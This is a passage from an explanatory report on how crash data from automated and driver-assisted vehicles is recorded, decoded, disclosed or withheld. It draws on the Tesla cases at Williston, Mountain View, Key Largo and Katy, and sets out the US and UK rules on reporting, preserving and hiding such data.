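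The new regulation could also fill a large gap in evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group agreed to require images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it, although the final edits in June changed some of the recording specifications again. This 14-second window would have covered the whole period from the first radar detection in Tempe, and probably the dragging in San Francisco. If Cruise's car sped up and slowed down steadily, travelling 20 feet at a peak of 7.7 mph took about three and a half seconds.

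The US does not apply these UN regulations. NHTSA says it would have to start its own rulemaking if the US voted for a parallel global agreement on such recorders.

### Pedestrian crashes that an EDR can miss

An EDR saves data only after a trigger. Under Part 563, the car's speed must change by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, or a single-use restraint such as an airbag must fire. A pedestrian is usually too light to change the car's speed that much.

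Part 563 did not require an EDR to save anything about Herzberg's death unless the seat-belt tensioner that tightened after the impact was a single-use type. The airbags did not fire, and the impact would not have reached the rule's speed-change threshold. If Uber's car weighed 2,100 kg and Herzberg and her bicycle together weighed 85 kg, bringing them up to the car's full speed would have slowed the car by only about 4 percent, or 2.4 km/h. Hard braking would not have reached the threshold either, because that would take about 1.5 g. Volvo's modules held useful data because Volvo had designed them to record more than the minimum.

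The UN rule partly closes this gap by treating the activation of a pedestrian-protection system as a trigger, but it doesn't require cars to have such a system. When the EDR's memory is full, Part 563 also lets the manufacturer choose whether a new crash without an airbag deployment overwrites an older one of the same kind or goes unrecorded.

### How investigators handle flight recorders

After an air crash, investigators take the flight recorders from the wreckage and read them in a government laboratory, such as the NTSB's in Washington. The airline and the aircraft's manufacturer can help interpret the data, but they don't perform the first download alone. In the Tempe police garage, by contrast, Uber's employees downloaded the data while officers watched.

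Aviation black boxes usually have memory that survives a crash, continuous recording and an independent power supply, according to Setiadji and colleagues. Strandberg and colleagues note that flight recorders can store hundreds of measurements for many hours, while a car's event data recorder (EDR) covers seconds. Cars also have weaker physical protection for their data. In February 2026, the UN working group had not decided whether cars' crash data should be stored in a form that resists fire, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

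A similar box for self-driving cars could hold the software's decisions and a short period of video. Investigators would then have their own copy of the data before asking the manufacturer to explain it.

Physical custody of the recorders has to begin at once, as a dispute over an Air France crash shows. On June 26, 1988, an Airbus A320 made a low pass over the airfield at Habsheim, in eastern France, during an air show. It hit the trees beyond the runway, and three of the 136 people on board died. French investigators concluded from the recorders that the crew had flown too low and too slowly and applied power too late. The captain, Michel Asseline, said he had applied power earlier and the engines had been slow to respond. He accused officials of tampering with the recordings.

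His supporters pointed out that France's civil aviation authority had the recorders for about ten days before the courts took charge of them. The authority had certified the A320 earlier that year, so it had an interest in the result. In 1998, a forensic institute in Lausanne, Switzerland, compared photographs and concluded that the flight data recorder in evidence was not the one officials had removed from the crash site.

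The investigators maintained that the recordings were genuine, and a French court convicted Asseline of manslaughter in 1997. Spectators' film supports the official account of how low the aircraft flew, but it can't show when Asseline moved the thrust levers. The photographs give reason to question the recorder's identity, but they are much weaker evidence than a serial number. They also don't show that anyone changed the data. If officials had photographed the serial numbers at the site, sealed the recorders in front of a representative of the crew and given the court a copy of the first readout, they could have answered the accusation directly.

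## Data that only the manufacturer can find or decode: the Tesla crashes

Even investigators who seize a car's recorder immediately may need the manufacturer to tell them what it contains. This has happened repeatedly with Tesla, whose cars can steer and control their speed but need a driver to supervise them. Tesla's basic system, Autopilot, combines cruise control with lane keeping.

### Williston, 2016

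On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car passed under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and the driver died.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a control unit in the car continually wrote the steering angle, pedal positions, speed and automation status to a removable SD card, with times derived from GPS. The card typically held data from the car's whole life, far more than an EDR's five seconds. The car uploaded the data to Tesla only occasionally, so to get anything newer than the last upload, someone had to force another upload, connect maintenance equipment or remove the card.

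Removing the card was easier than reading the data. The car had no EDR, and no commercial tool could read the control unit's data, so the NTSB relied on Tesla's own software. Tesla gave investigators 53 variables and 42 types of error message covering the 42 hours before the crash. Tesla also converted the stored values into engineering units, according to Electronic Design. Slides by NHTSA (2018) show that the agency also used data from Tesla when it examined the same model for defects.

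The speed an investigator reads from a file depends on how the stored number is converted. A file might store a speed as 740. If the unit is a tenth of a mile per hour, the car was doing 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit at Williston. If the unit is a tenth of a kilometre per hour, the car was doing about 46 mph. The file and its hash are the same in both cases, so an investigator needs the format's documentation or other evidence of the speed.

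The decoded data showed that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It once stayed on for almost six minutes without detecting them. He last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds, or about 2.3 miles, before the crash, when he set the cruise speed to 74 mph. The NTSB named Autopilot's design as a factor in his overreliance on it. As with Uber's log, such damaging contents are some evidence that the company didn't alter the data.

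The data still had two gaps. The NTSB found no record that the car had identified the truck. This could mean that the software detected nothing, or that it doesn't log such detections. The first explanation fits the other data, because the car neither slowed down nor warned the driver, but only Tesla knew what its software would have logged. The card also held camera images, which by design had no timestamps. Investigators concluded that the images showed an unrelated earlier event, so nobody outside Tesla could see how the truck had appeared on camera.

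The NTSB concluded that outsiders could not independently analyse or verify such data without the manufacturer. It made three recommendations on data:

- The Department of Transportation should define the data needed to understand an automated system's part in a crash, including whether the system or the driver was in control.
- NHTSA should use that definition as a benchmark for new cars, and investigators should have ready access to the data.
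- NHTSA should set a standard format for reporting data on automated systems, and manufacturers should report crashes and miles driven with the systems on.

Four years later, the NTSB (2021) told NHTSA that its investigators had since read EDRs from several crashes, but the data did not show whether the automation was on or what it had detected. Even a 20-second record of speed and braking can't show whether a person or a computer was steering. When NHTSA proposed longer EDR recordings, the NTSB (2022) replied that the proposal "barely addresses" its recommendations. The NTSB wanted EDRs to record the status of cruise control, lane centring, emergency braking and driver monitoring, and noted that the European Union already required data on driver-assistance systems.

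### Mountain View, 2018

On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, Walter Huang, died. Four days later, Tesla wrote that the damage had prevented it from retrieving the car's logs. It added that, out of respect for the family's privacy, it did not plan to share more details until the investigation was over.

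Teslarati reported that investigators had recovered two of the car's modules and planned to download the data with Tesla and the California Highway Patrol. On March 30, in the first week of the investigation, Tesla published details from the logs, which the Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted. The NTSB's *HWY18FH011 Preliminary* (2018) later described the same minutes more fully.

| | Tesla, March 30 | NTSB preliminary report |
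|---|---|---|
| Warnings to the driver | "several visual and one audible" warning earlier in the drive | Two visual and one audible, all more than 15 minutes before the crash |
| Hands on the wheel | Not detected in the last 6 seconds | Not detected in the last 6 seconds, but detected for 34 of the last 60 |
| Driver's response | None, despite about 5 seconds and 150 metres of clear view | No braking or evasive steering |
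| Car's movements | Not mentioned | Steered left 7 seconds before the crash, then sped up from 62 to 70.8 mph in the last 3 seconds |

Tesla's figures are consistent with the NTSB's speeds, since covering 150 metres in five seconds means averaging 67 mph. But Tesla left out that the car itself had steered toward the barrier and accelerated, and readers of its account could easily conclude that Huang had ignored warnings just before he died. Tesla disclosed selectively from a genuine log, and at the time the public had no other version to compare it with.

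Tesla was a party to the investigation and had agreed not to release such information. The NTSB said it was unhappy with the release but needed Tesla's cooperation (The Truth About Cars, *NTSB Irked by Release of Tesla Crash Details*, 2018). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that Tesla would always release "critical crash data affecting public safety immediately" (Fortune, 2018).

The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, explained the rules to Musk by telephone on April 6, and Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party. A few days later, Tesla issued another statement, which blamed the crash on Huang's inattention. In a letter to Musk, the NTSB (2018) called that statement incomplete and speculative and confirmed that it had revoked Tesla's party status.

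According to *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018), Tesla said it had withdrawn by choice the day before the NTSB's call, so that it could correct misleading claims about Autopilot. It accused the NTSB of caring more about headlines than safety and of releasing incomplete information itself. Business Insurance's *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash* quotes Tesla's objection that the ban on releasing Autopilot information "fundamentally affects public safety negatively".

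Tesla's argument for releasing information quickly had some merit, because it expected the investigation to take 12 to 24 months and a warning drawn from the logs could have helped other drivers long before then. But its release didn't mention what those drivers most needed to know, which was that Autopilot could steer a car toward a barrier.

The NTSB still had data after the rupture, and its summary of the finished investigation, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, draws on data downloaded from the car. The NTSB found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and that Huang had not reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone. Tesla was right about Huang's inattention, but it had given the public only half of the explanation.

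### Key Largo, 2019, and the missing snapshot

The dispute after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, was about whether a crucial file existed, unlike in Mountain View, where everyone knew that the logs existed.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Claims Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in federal court in Miami, in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

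The most detailed account of the data dispute is Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025), which is hostile to Tesla and relies on the news site Electrek's reading of the trial transcripts. It describes these events:

1. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car bundled its video, EDR data and internal network messages into a "collision snapshot" and uploaded it to Tesla. Tesla's server acknowledged receipt, and the car deleted its own copy.
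2. A police investigator asked Tesla for data. He testified that a Tesla lawyer asked him for a letter and added, "I'll tell you what to put in the letter". In response to the letter, Tesla sent call logs from the infotainment system and an owner's manual, but not the snapshot.
3. Police took the car's computer to a Tesla service centre for help. Technicians there said the data was corrupted.
4. During the lawsuit, Tesla told the plaintiffs that the snapshot did not exist.
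5. Forensic experts gained access to the computer and found metadata, information about a file rather than its contents, showing that the car had created the snapshot and sent it to Tesla. Tesla then acknowledged that it had the data.

The deletion had left traces on the computer, as deletions often do. A deleted file's contents can also stay on the storage chip until something overwrites them.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the court that the snapshot showed Autopilot engaged, the car's speed and acceleration, and McGee's hands off the wheel. The snapshot also mattered to Tesla's defence, because Tesla argued that McGee was at fault for speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

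### Concealment or mistake

The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had hidden or lost key evidence. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data was there.

Mistakes could explain part of what happened. The service technicians were examining a computer that had already deleted its copy, and a file that won't open can look corrupted. If a lawyer asks engineers for a file and they search the wrong server, the lawyer may get a wrong answer. Honest staff could have repeated that answer for years without rechecking it.

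This explanation accounts less well for a Tesla lawyer helping to word a police request that produced everything except the most useful file. Schreiber also claimed that Tesla had used the snapshot in its own analysis of the crash. If Tesla's engineers did that analysis before the company denied having the snapshot, somebody at Tesla knew the denial was false. If they did it only after the experts found the snapshot, Tesla's explanation could still be true.

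Techdirt says that Tesla invented an "auto-delete" feature to explain the missing file, but its own account does not support that claim. The same article says the car deleted its copy after the upload. The two statements appear to conflict, though they may refer to different files.

### The verdict and the appeal

On August 1, 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash. It awarded $200 million in punitive damages and set Tesla's share of the compensation at $43 million, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. That share implies total compensation of about $130 million. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, called the verdict the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death directly tied to Autopilot's operation.

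The jury was deciding whether Tesla shared responsibility for the crash, not whether it had deliberately hidden the snapshot. The dispute over the snapshot may still have influenced the jurors, since both sides' credibility was at stake and the plaintiffs' closing argument attacked Tesla's honesty about Autopilot, but the size of the award isn't evidence of how much. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*, Tesla's lawyers said the plaintiffs had invented a story that blamed the car, although the driver had accepted responsibility "from day one".

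Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On July 9, two groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to the size of the punitive award and to any duty to add non-standard safety features. It lists the appeal as pending. Electrek reported that Florida's attorney general has also filed arguments, which overlap with a failed state bill to limit manufacturers' liability.

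### Katy, Texas, 2026

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, drove straight through a junction where drivers must turn right. It crashed into a brick house and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver told police that he had been using Tesla's self-driving software, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* adds that he said he had passed out.

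Within four days, Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla executive, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. He said the car had reached 73 mph and that the pedal had stayed down even after the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report from July 15, gives nearly the same account. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, but had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The driver was right that the system had been on, though if he meant that it had chosen the speed, he was wrong.

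Covering Katy News described this as independent confirmation of Tesla's statement, but the evidence for that is weak. The NTSB attributes the finding to "electronic data recovered from the vehicle" and does not identify who extracted or decoded it. Tesla and the county sheriff's office are both parties to the investigation. If Tesla decoded the log for the NTSB, the finding shows that Tesla described its own log accurately in June, but it isn't a second source for the pedal reading.

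Security camera footage provides independent evidence, though it couldn't show the driver's foot. It shows the car continuing straight through the junction and into the house, and investigators could use it to check the speed. At 73 mph a car covers about 107 feet a second, so a camera recording 15 frames a second would capture about 14 frames as the car passed between two landmarks 100 feet apart. An error of one frame would change the result by about 5 mph, so even a cheap camera could distinguish 73 mph from 30.

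The best check on the pedal would be the car's EDR, because the federal rule requires an EDR to record the accelerator or throttle. Investigators no longer need a Tesla technician to extract those data. Tesla publishes instructions for connecting a cable and a computer to the restraint control module, which contains the EDR. But according to a sample report from Tesla (2019), users must upload the extracted file to Tesla's online service to get a readable report. Tesla updates the service periodically and advises users to make sure their report comes from the latest version. A later version could decode the same file differently, so an investigator should hash and keep the raw file before uploading it.

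The NTSB has extracted Tesla data in its own laboratory. After a 2021 crash in Spring, Texas, police thought nobody had been in the driver's seat. The laboratory repaired the fire-damaged event data recorder (EDR) and downloaded its data with help from the company that made the module, which had less at stake than Tesla in whether Autopilot was blamed. The data showed that both front seats were occupied and that the driver had pressed the accelerator as far as 98.8 percent.

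Even a perfectly verified pedal reading would not show whether the driver in the Katy crash pressed the accelerator deliberately. He could have been unconscious or mistaken it for the brake. According to The Next Web, investigators found searches on his phone for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches suggest that he found the software too cautious, but they don't show what he was doing that evening. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, and Avila's family has sued him and Tesla. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

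Tesla publicly described the logs within days of the Katy and Mountain View crashes, where they helped its case. In Key Largo, the plaintiffs needed forensic experts and a lawsuit to get the snapshot. Three crashes are too few to show that Tesla has a policy, and an honest company also has good reason to correct a false accusation quickly. But outsiders can't treat a quick release as evidence of openness if the company decides each time whether to release anything.

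### Two disputes in China

A 2021 dispute in China was over how much of the log the owner could see. A Model 3 crashed in Henan province in February, and its owner said the brakes failed. In April she climbed onto a Tesla at the Shanghai motor show to protest. A market regulator in Zhengzhou then ordered Tesla to give her the complete driving data from the half hour before the crash.

The next day, Tesla gave a newspaper its account of the last minute. According to Tesla, the car was travelling at 118.5 km/h when the driver last braked, and its brakes and automatic systems slowed it to 48.5 km/h before the collision. The owner's family objected to the publication. Even if all the figures were correct, a minute of selected values could not settle a dispute about whether the pedal, the sensors and the brakes had been consistent with one another. An outside engineer would have needed the raw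 signals, their definitions and data from the preceding half hour.

An earlier crash was handled better because someone outside Tesla could decode the data. In January 2016, a Tesla crashed in Hebei province, killing its driver. Tesla said the damaged car had not been able to transmit its data, so it could not know whether Autopilot was on. The data was on an SD card, as in Williston. By 2018, Tesla had provided a key so that a third party could decode the card for the court case. Chinese media later reported that the family had also sent the data to Tesla, which acknowledged that Autopilot had been on. The examiner still depended on Tesla's definitions but could at least look through the whole card.

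### What outsiders need besides an intact file

An intact record is of little use to investigators if only the company knows it exists or can read it. In Key Largo, a hash of the snapshot could have shown that Tesla's server copy had not changed, but police who didn't know about the snapshot could not have asked for the hash or the copy. Three measures would have helped at different points.

**Independent extraction** means that someone other than the manufacturer copies the car's storage before the manufacturer handles it. The copy should include every bit, not only the files the system lists, because the unlisted parts may contain deleted files and traces of uploads. Police in the Key Largo case had the computer but took it to Tesla. If a forensic laboratory had copied it beforehand, the laboratory might have found the metadata in 2019, and nothing done at the service centre could have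 affected that copy. The copy won't include data that exists only on a server, and investigators may need the manufacturer's key to read it. However, they can use a trace of an upload to identify which file to demand.

Published formats would let several laboratories decode the same file and compare their results. A useful format gives each value's unit, how often the car records it and what causes the car to save it. With that information, the NTSB could have judged for itself what the missing truck detection in the Williston crash meant. A company might still record data in a different format from the one it published, but engineers could test for this by driving the same model with their own instruments on board.

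Publishing the definition of "Autosteer on" or "accelerator at 100 percent" reveals far less than publishing the software that recognises a truck. Manufacturers can still object that formats reveal trade secrets, and the NTSB accepted that they have a strong commercial interest in their data. But Tesla already explains some of these terms to its customers. Its *Vehicle Data Report*, which its systems generate automatically after events such as a collision, comes with definitions and a set of log data that Tesla chooses.

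A second copy, held by an outsider, guards against loss and false denials. Volvo's modules partly served this purpose in Tempe by recording the car's motion separately from Uber's log. For a file like the Key Largo snapshot, the car could send a regulator or an independent archive either the full data or only a notice of a few hundred bytes with the file's name, size, time and hash. The recipient would have known three minutes after the crash that a collision snapshot existed, and Tesla could not have denied this to the police or the plaintiffs without contradicting the notice. The notice would also raise fewer privacy concerns than a full copy because it would contain no video of the driver and no location history.

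## Legal duties to keep, report and hand over crash data

No federal rule requires a car to send a regulator notice that a crash file exists. If a company did not record the crash data, deleted it or denies having it, investigators and crash victims depend on laws that require companies to record, keep and disclose such data.

### Keeping the data

Under US civil law, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. After a fatal crash, that is usually as soon as it learns of the death. It must then stop its servers from deleting the trip's data on schedule. The law doesn't list which files to keep, and usually nobody checks whether the company has kept them until a lawsuit is under way.

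NTSB regulations require an aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage, recorders and related records until the agency takes custody of them, but the NTSB has no equivalent rule for road crashes. NHTSA requires manufacturers to keep records of malfunctions that may affect safety, but a company that thinks its software worked properly could decide that the requirement doesn't cover a crash log.

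California's Vehicle Code goes further, requiring a manufacturer that applies to operate self-driving cars on public roads to certify that each car stores its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be stored in a read-only format and kept for three years. In Tempe, such a recording would have covered the whole approach to Herzberg, but not the labels that Uber's software gave her. In San Francisco, the recording could have ended before the dragging, because the law sets no minimum for the period after impact.

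### Reporting the crash

NHTSA learns of most automated-driving crashes through a standing order that it first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to named manufacturers and to companies that operate self-driving cars, 106 in total according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The order covers ADSs and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed but need a driver's constant attention, such as Tesla's Autopilot.

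A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. An attempt to switch the system on counts too, even if the attempt failed.

| Crash | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag fired, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days after the company learns of it |
| A vehicle needed towing (ADS only) | Five days after the company learns of it |
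| Other property damage likely to exceed $1,000, or less if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved (ADS only) | 15th of the following month |
| Important new information about a crash in a five-day report | 15th of the following month |

Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to update the report. These deadlines applied to the two reports for which NHTSA later penalised Cruise. NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. The longer deadline also leaves more time for data to be lost. The order requires companies to submit a form, which includes a question about what data are available, but not the log itself.

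When several companies share responsibility for a car, only one now has to report a crash, unless another has materially different information. NHTSA found that duplicate reports added little and sometimes caused confusion. But a second company's account can be a useful check, as Volvo's data were in Tempe. A company also can't easily tell whether its information differs from a report it hasn't seen.

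The order also covers only crashes the company knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from NTSB investigators. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* uses these delays to argue that any company able to receive data from its cars should have a duty to identify crashes. The NTSB (2026) wants NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturers of crashes automatically.

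In its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA rejected changes to the crash-reporting order for now, noting that companies must already act on information from any source, including news reports and lawsuits. The order expires in April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. That would reopen the argument over what companies must report and what they may hide.

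### Tesla's redacted reports

Companies can claim confidentiality for three parts of a crash report: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. NHTSA treats everything else as public. To redact a narrative, a company must mark the exact words it considers confidential and send NHTSA a supporting letter with full and redacted copies. Because NHTSA receives the full copy, the redactions hide information only from the public.

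Tesla redacts all three parts of almost every driver-assistance report. Lambert (2026) found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla had blacked out 99.9 percent of its narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted almost none. Tesla files about 85 percent of the industry's driver-assistance reports. Lambert thinks this is partly because Tesla's customers drive more miles with such systems on than other companies' customers. Tesla may also be better at detecting its own crashes than a company that learns of its crashes from social media.

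Lambert has been matching the reports to crashes in the news. The public fields include the city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time of day in UTC, the international reference time. A crash at 9:25 p.m. in Florida in October, for example, is listed as 1:25 a.m. Lambert converts the time and compares it with the time police gave, then checks the place, the vehicle and whether anyone died.

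According to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), two of the matched reports describe deaths in October 2025. One crash was on Interstate 4 in Florida and the other on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. In each, a 2020 Model 3 had stopped in a live lane, another vehicle hit it from behind, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla reported a speed of 0 mph and confirmed that a driver-assistance system had been engaged.

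The public still can't tell why the cars stopped. The software may have braked for no reason or because the driver had become unresponsive, or the driver may have taken over and braked within the 30-second window. The redacted narratives might show which explanation is right. The matches are convincing, though, because two fatal crashes involving the same model in the same city at the same time would be a rare coincidence.

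Lambert counted 236 reported crashes for July 2026, the most in any month (*Tesla's record month*, 2026). Four were fatal crashes that the public had not connected with Tesla's software. In November, Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes in which the software was engaged (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026).

The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the redacted information. In a 2025 filing in that case, Tesla argued that competitors could use the information to judge how well each version of its system performed. The law is fairly favourable to Tesla here. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which NHTSA's order cites, the Supreme Court ruled that commercial information can be confidential if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The company need not prove that disclosure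 would cause substantial competitive harm.

Tesla's argument is reasonable for the software version but weak for the narrative. A competitor learns little about Tesla's technology from reading that a car stopped on a freeway and a truck hit it. Tesla undermined the argument in May 2026 by releasing the narratives of all 17 reported crashes involving its robotaxis. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them, so Tesla had been withholding evidence that helped it. But Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported from the narratives that remote operators had been driving in at least two of the crashes.

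NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether a confidentiality claim is valid. In a June letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked why NHTSA let Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). That overstates the redactions, since Lambert could identify crashes from the details that remained. But the senators had good reason to ask why the agency accepts blanket claims when, under its own order, they should be "narrowly tailored".

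### Orders, subpoenas and warrants

NHTSA can also demand answers from a single company. In September 2026, its *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) asked how Tesla knew that its Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, met federal safety standards. A Tesla officer had to swear that the company had searched diligently and that its answers were complete. The same requirement would be useful after a crash because it makes a named person responsible for omissions that a hash could not reveal. Tesla answered the 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its response contains no information.

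The NTSB can subpoena witnesses and evidence, question people under oath, and inspect a company's records and facilities. If a car company disobeys a court order enforcing a subpoena, the court can punish it for contempt. The company can't refuse to hand over its logs on the ground that they would incriminate it, because the US privilege against self-incrimination doesn't cover companies.

Police usually need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to believe the search will find evidence of a crime. With a warrant, police can seize a car's computer immediately, whereas a subpoena leaves the company to search its own files and decide which ones match the request. A warrant helps less with data on a server, because police will probably still need the company's staff to find the files.

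### Disclosure and lost data in lawsuits

In a federal lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Plaintiffs who don't know which logs exist can use Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to require the company to provide a witness who will explain under oath which files a car creates after a crash, where it sends them and how long the company keeps them. The company must prepare that witness using the information reasonably available to it. Plaintiffs still depend on the company to answer accurately, and in the Key Largo case Tesla's answer about the snapshot was wrong.

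Rule 37(e) covers electronic data that a party has lost. The judge considers these questions:

1. Should the party have kept the data because it expected a lawsuit or was already in one?
2. Did it lose the data because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them?
3. Is it impossible to restore the data or get them from another source?
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case?
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the data?

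If the first four answers are yes, the judge can order whatever is needed to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The most severe sanctions require a yes to the fifth question. The judge can then tell the jury to presume that the data were unfavourable to the party that lost them, or decide the whole case against that party. Even gross negligence isn't enough for these sanctions, because the committee that drafted the rule reasoned that data lost through carelessness might have helped the party that lost them.

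Suppose a robotaxi company's servers delete trip data after 30 days, and nobody stops the deletion after a fatal crash. The company has probably broken its duty to preserve evidence. But unless the plaintiffs can show that somebody let the deletion happen on purpose, the judge can't tell the jury to presume that the log showed a fault. This rule protects honest companies from losing a case because of a clerical error, but it also means that a company with a damaging log faces less legal risk if a careless policy deletes the log than if someone orders the deletion by email.

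If a company still has data but won't hand it over, other parts of Rule 37 apply instead of Rule 37(e), and a company that disobeys a court's disclosure order can lose the case. State courts have their own rules. In Florida, the family of a 19-year-old who died in a crash asked a state court for "case-ending sanctions" against Tesla, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. The family says Tesla repeatedly refused to provide records of underbody impact tests.

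### Penalties for false or hidden records

Federal penalties depend heavily on what the government can prove about intent.

| Law | What it punishes | Intent required | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties under the Standing General Order | Late, incomplete or untruthful reports | None | $27,874 per violation per day, up to $139,356,994 for a related series |
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | False statements to a federal agency, or concealing an important fact from it | Knowing and wilful | 5 years in prison for most offences |
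| 18 U.S.C. 1519 | Altering, destroying, hiding or falsifying a record | Knowing, and meant to impede, obstruct or influence a federal matter | 20 years in prison |
| 49 U.S.C. 30170 | False or withheld safety information in reports to NHTSA | Specific intent to mislead NHTSA about a defect that caused death or serious injury | 15 years in prison |

The reporting order also makes silence riskier. Courts generally treat silence as criminal concealment under section 1001 only if the person had a legal duty to speak, and the order creates one. This may help explain why the charge against Cruise concerned its written report rather than its silence in the meeting with NHTSA.

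Prison sentences apply only to individuals. A company convicted of a federal felony generally faces a fine of up to $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is higher. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000. NHTSA's civil penalties can be much larger. At the maximum daily rate, a company that left one false report uncorrected for a year could owe about $10.2 million.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

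Section 24 of the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it an offence for a company that runs self-driving vehicles, or is applying to run them, to give the government false or misleading information relevant to their safety. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that withholding such information can also be an offence. Failing to answer a formal demand for information can be an offence under section 20.

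Prosecutors would not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, but the company could defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Under a rule like this, it would not have been enough for Cruise to show that the paralegal who drafted its first report didn't know about the dragging. Cruise would have had to show that it had a sound process for checking the report, even though three people who reviewed the draft left the dragging out.

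Section 25 creates a more serious offence when the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and a death or serious injury follows. It targets companies that hide a known fault before someone gets hurt. Hiding the facts of a crash that has already happened would normally fall under the ordinary offences, unless a similar crash followed.

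The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame. They resemble the NTSB's investigators and have legal powers to obtain evidence. The transport secretary appoints them but is also responsible for authorising the vehicles, so their independence will depend partly on how well the government separates the two jobs.

Companies don't yet face these offences. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* labels sections 20 and 24 "prospective", which means they are not in force. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Even then, the Act won't cover crashes like those in Tesla's redacted reports, because it regulates vehicles that can drive themselves without a human monitoring them.

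### Trade secrets, privacy and the incentive to record less

Companies' legitimate interest in protecting their designs justifies limiting who sees the data, but not withholding it from investigators. NHTSA receives the full report even when the public doesn't. In a lawsuit, a judge can allow only named experts to examine a company's software and order them to keep it secret. Federal law lets the NTSB publish trade secrets when public health or safety requires it, after giving the company a chance to comment. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details need protection but argues that the facts of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

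Privacy is a stronger objection, because crash data can reveal where people went and what they did in their cars. The federal law that gives owners control over EDR data makes exceptions for court orders and for NTSB and NHTSA investigations, but it restricts the release of owners' identities in those investigations. NHTSA also removes personal information before it publishes crash reports each month, according to *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. Anyone who matches a report to a news story can still often learn the victim's name. But news outlets have usually reported the death already, and removing the time and place would make it much harder for outsiders to check a company's reports.

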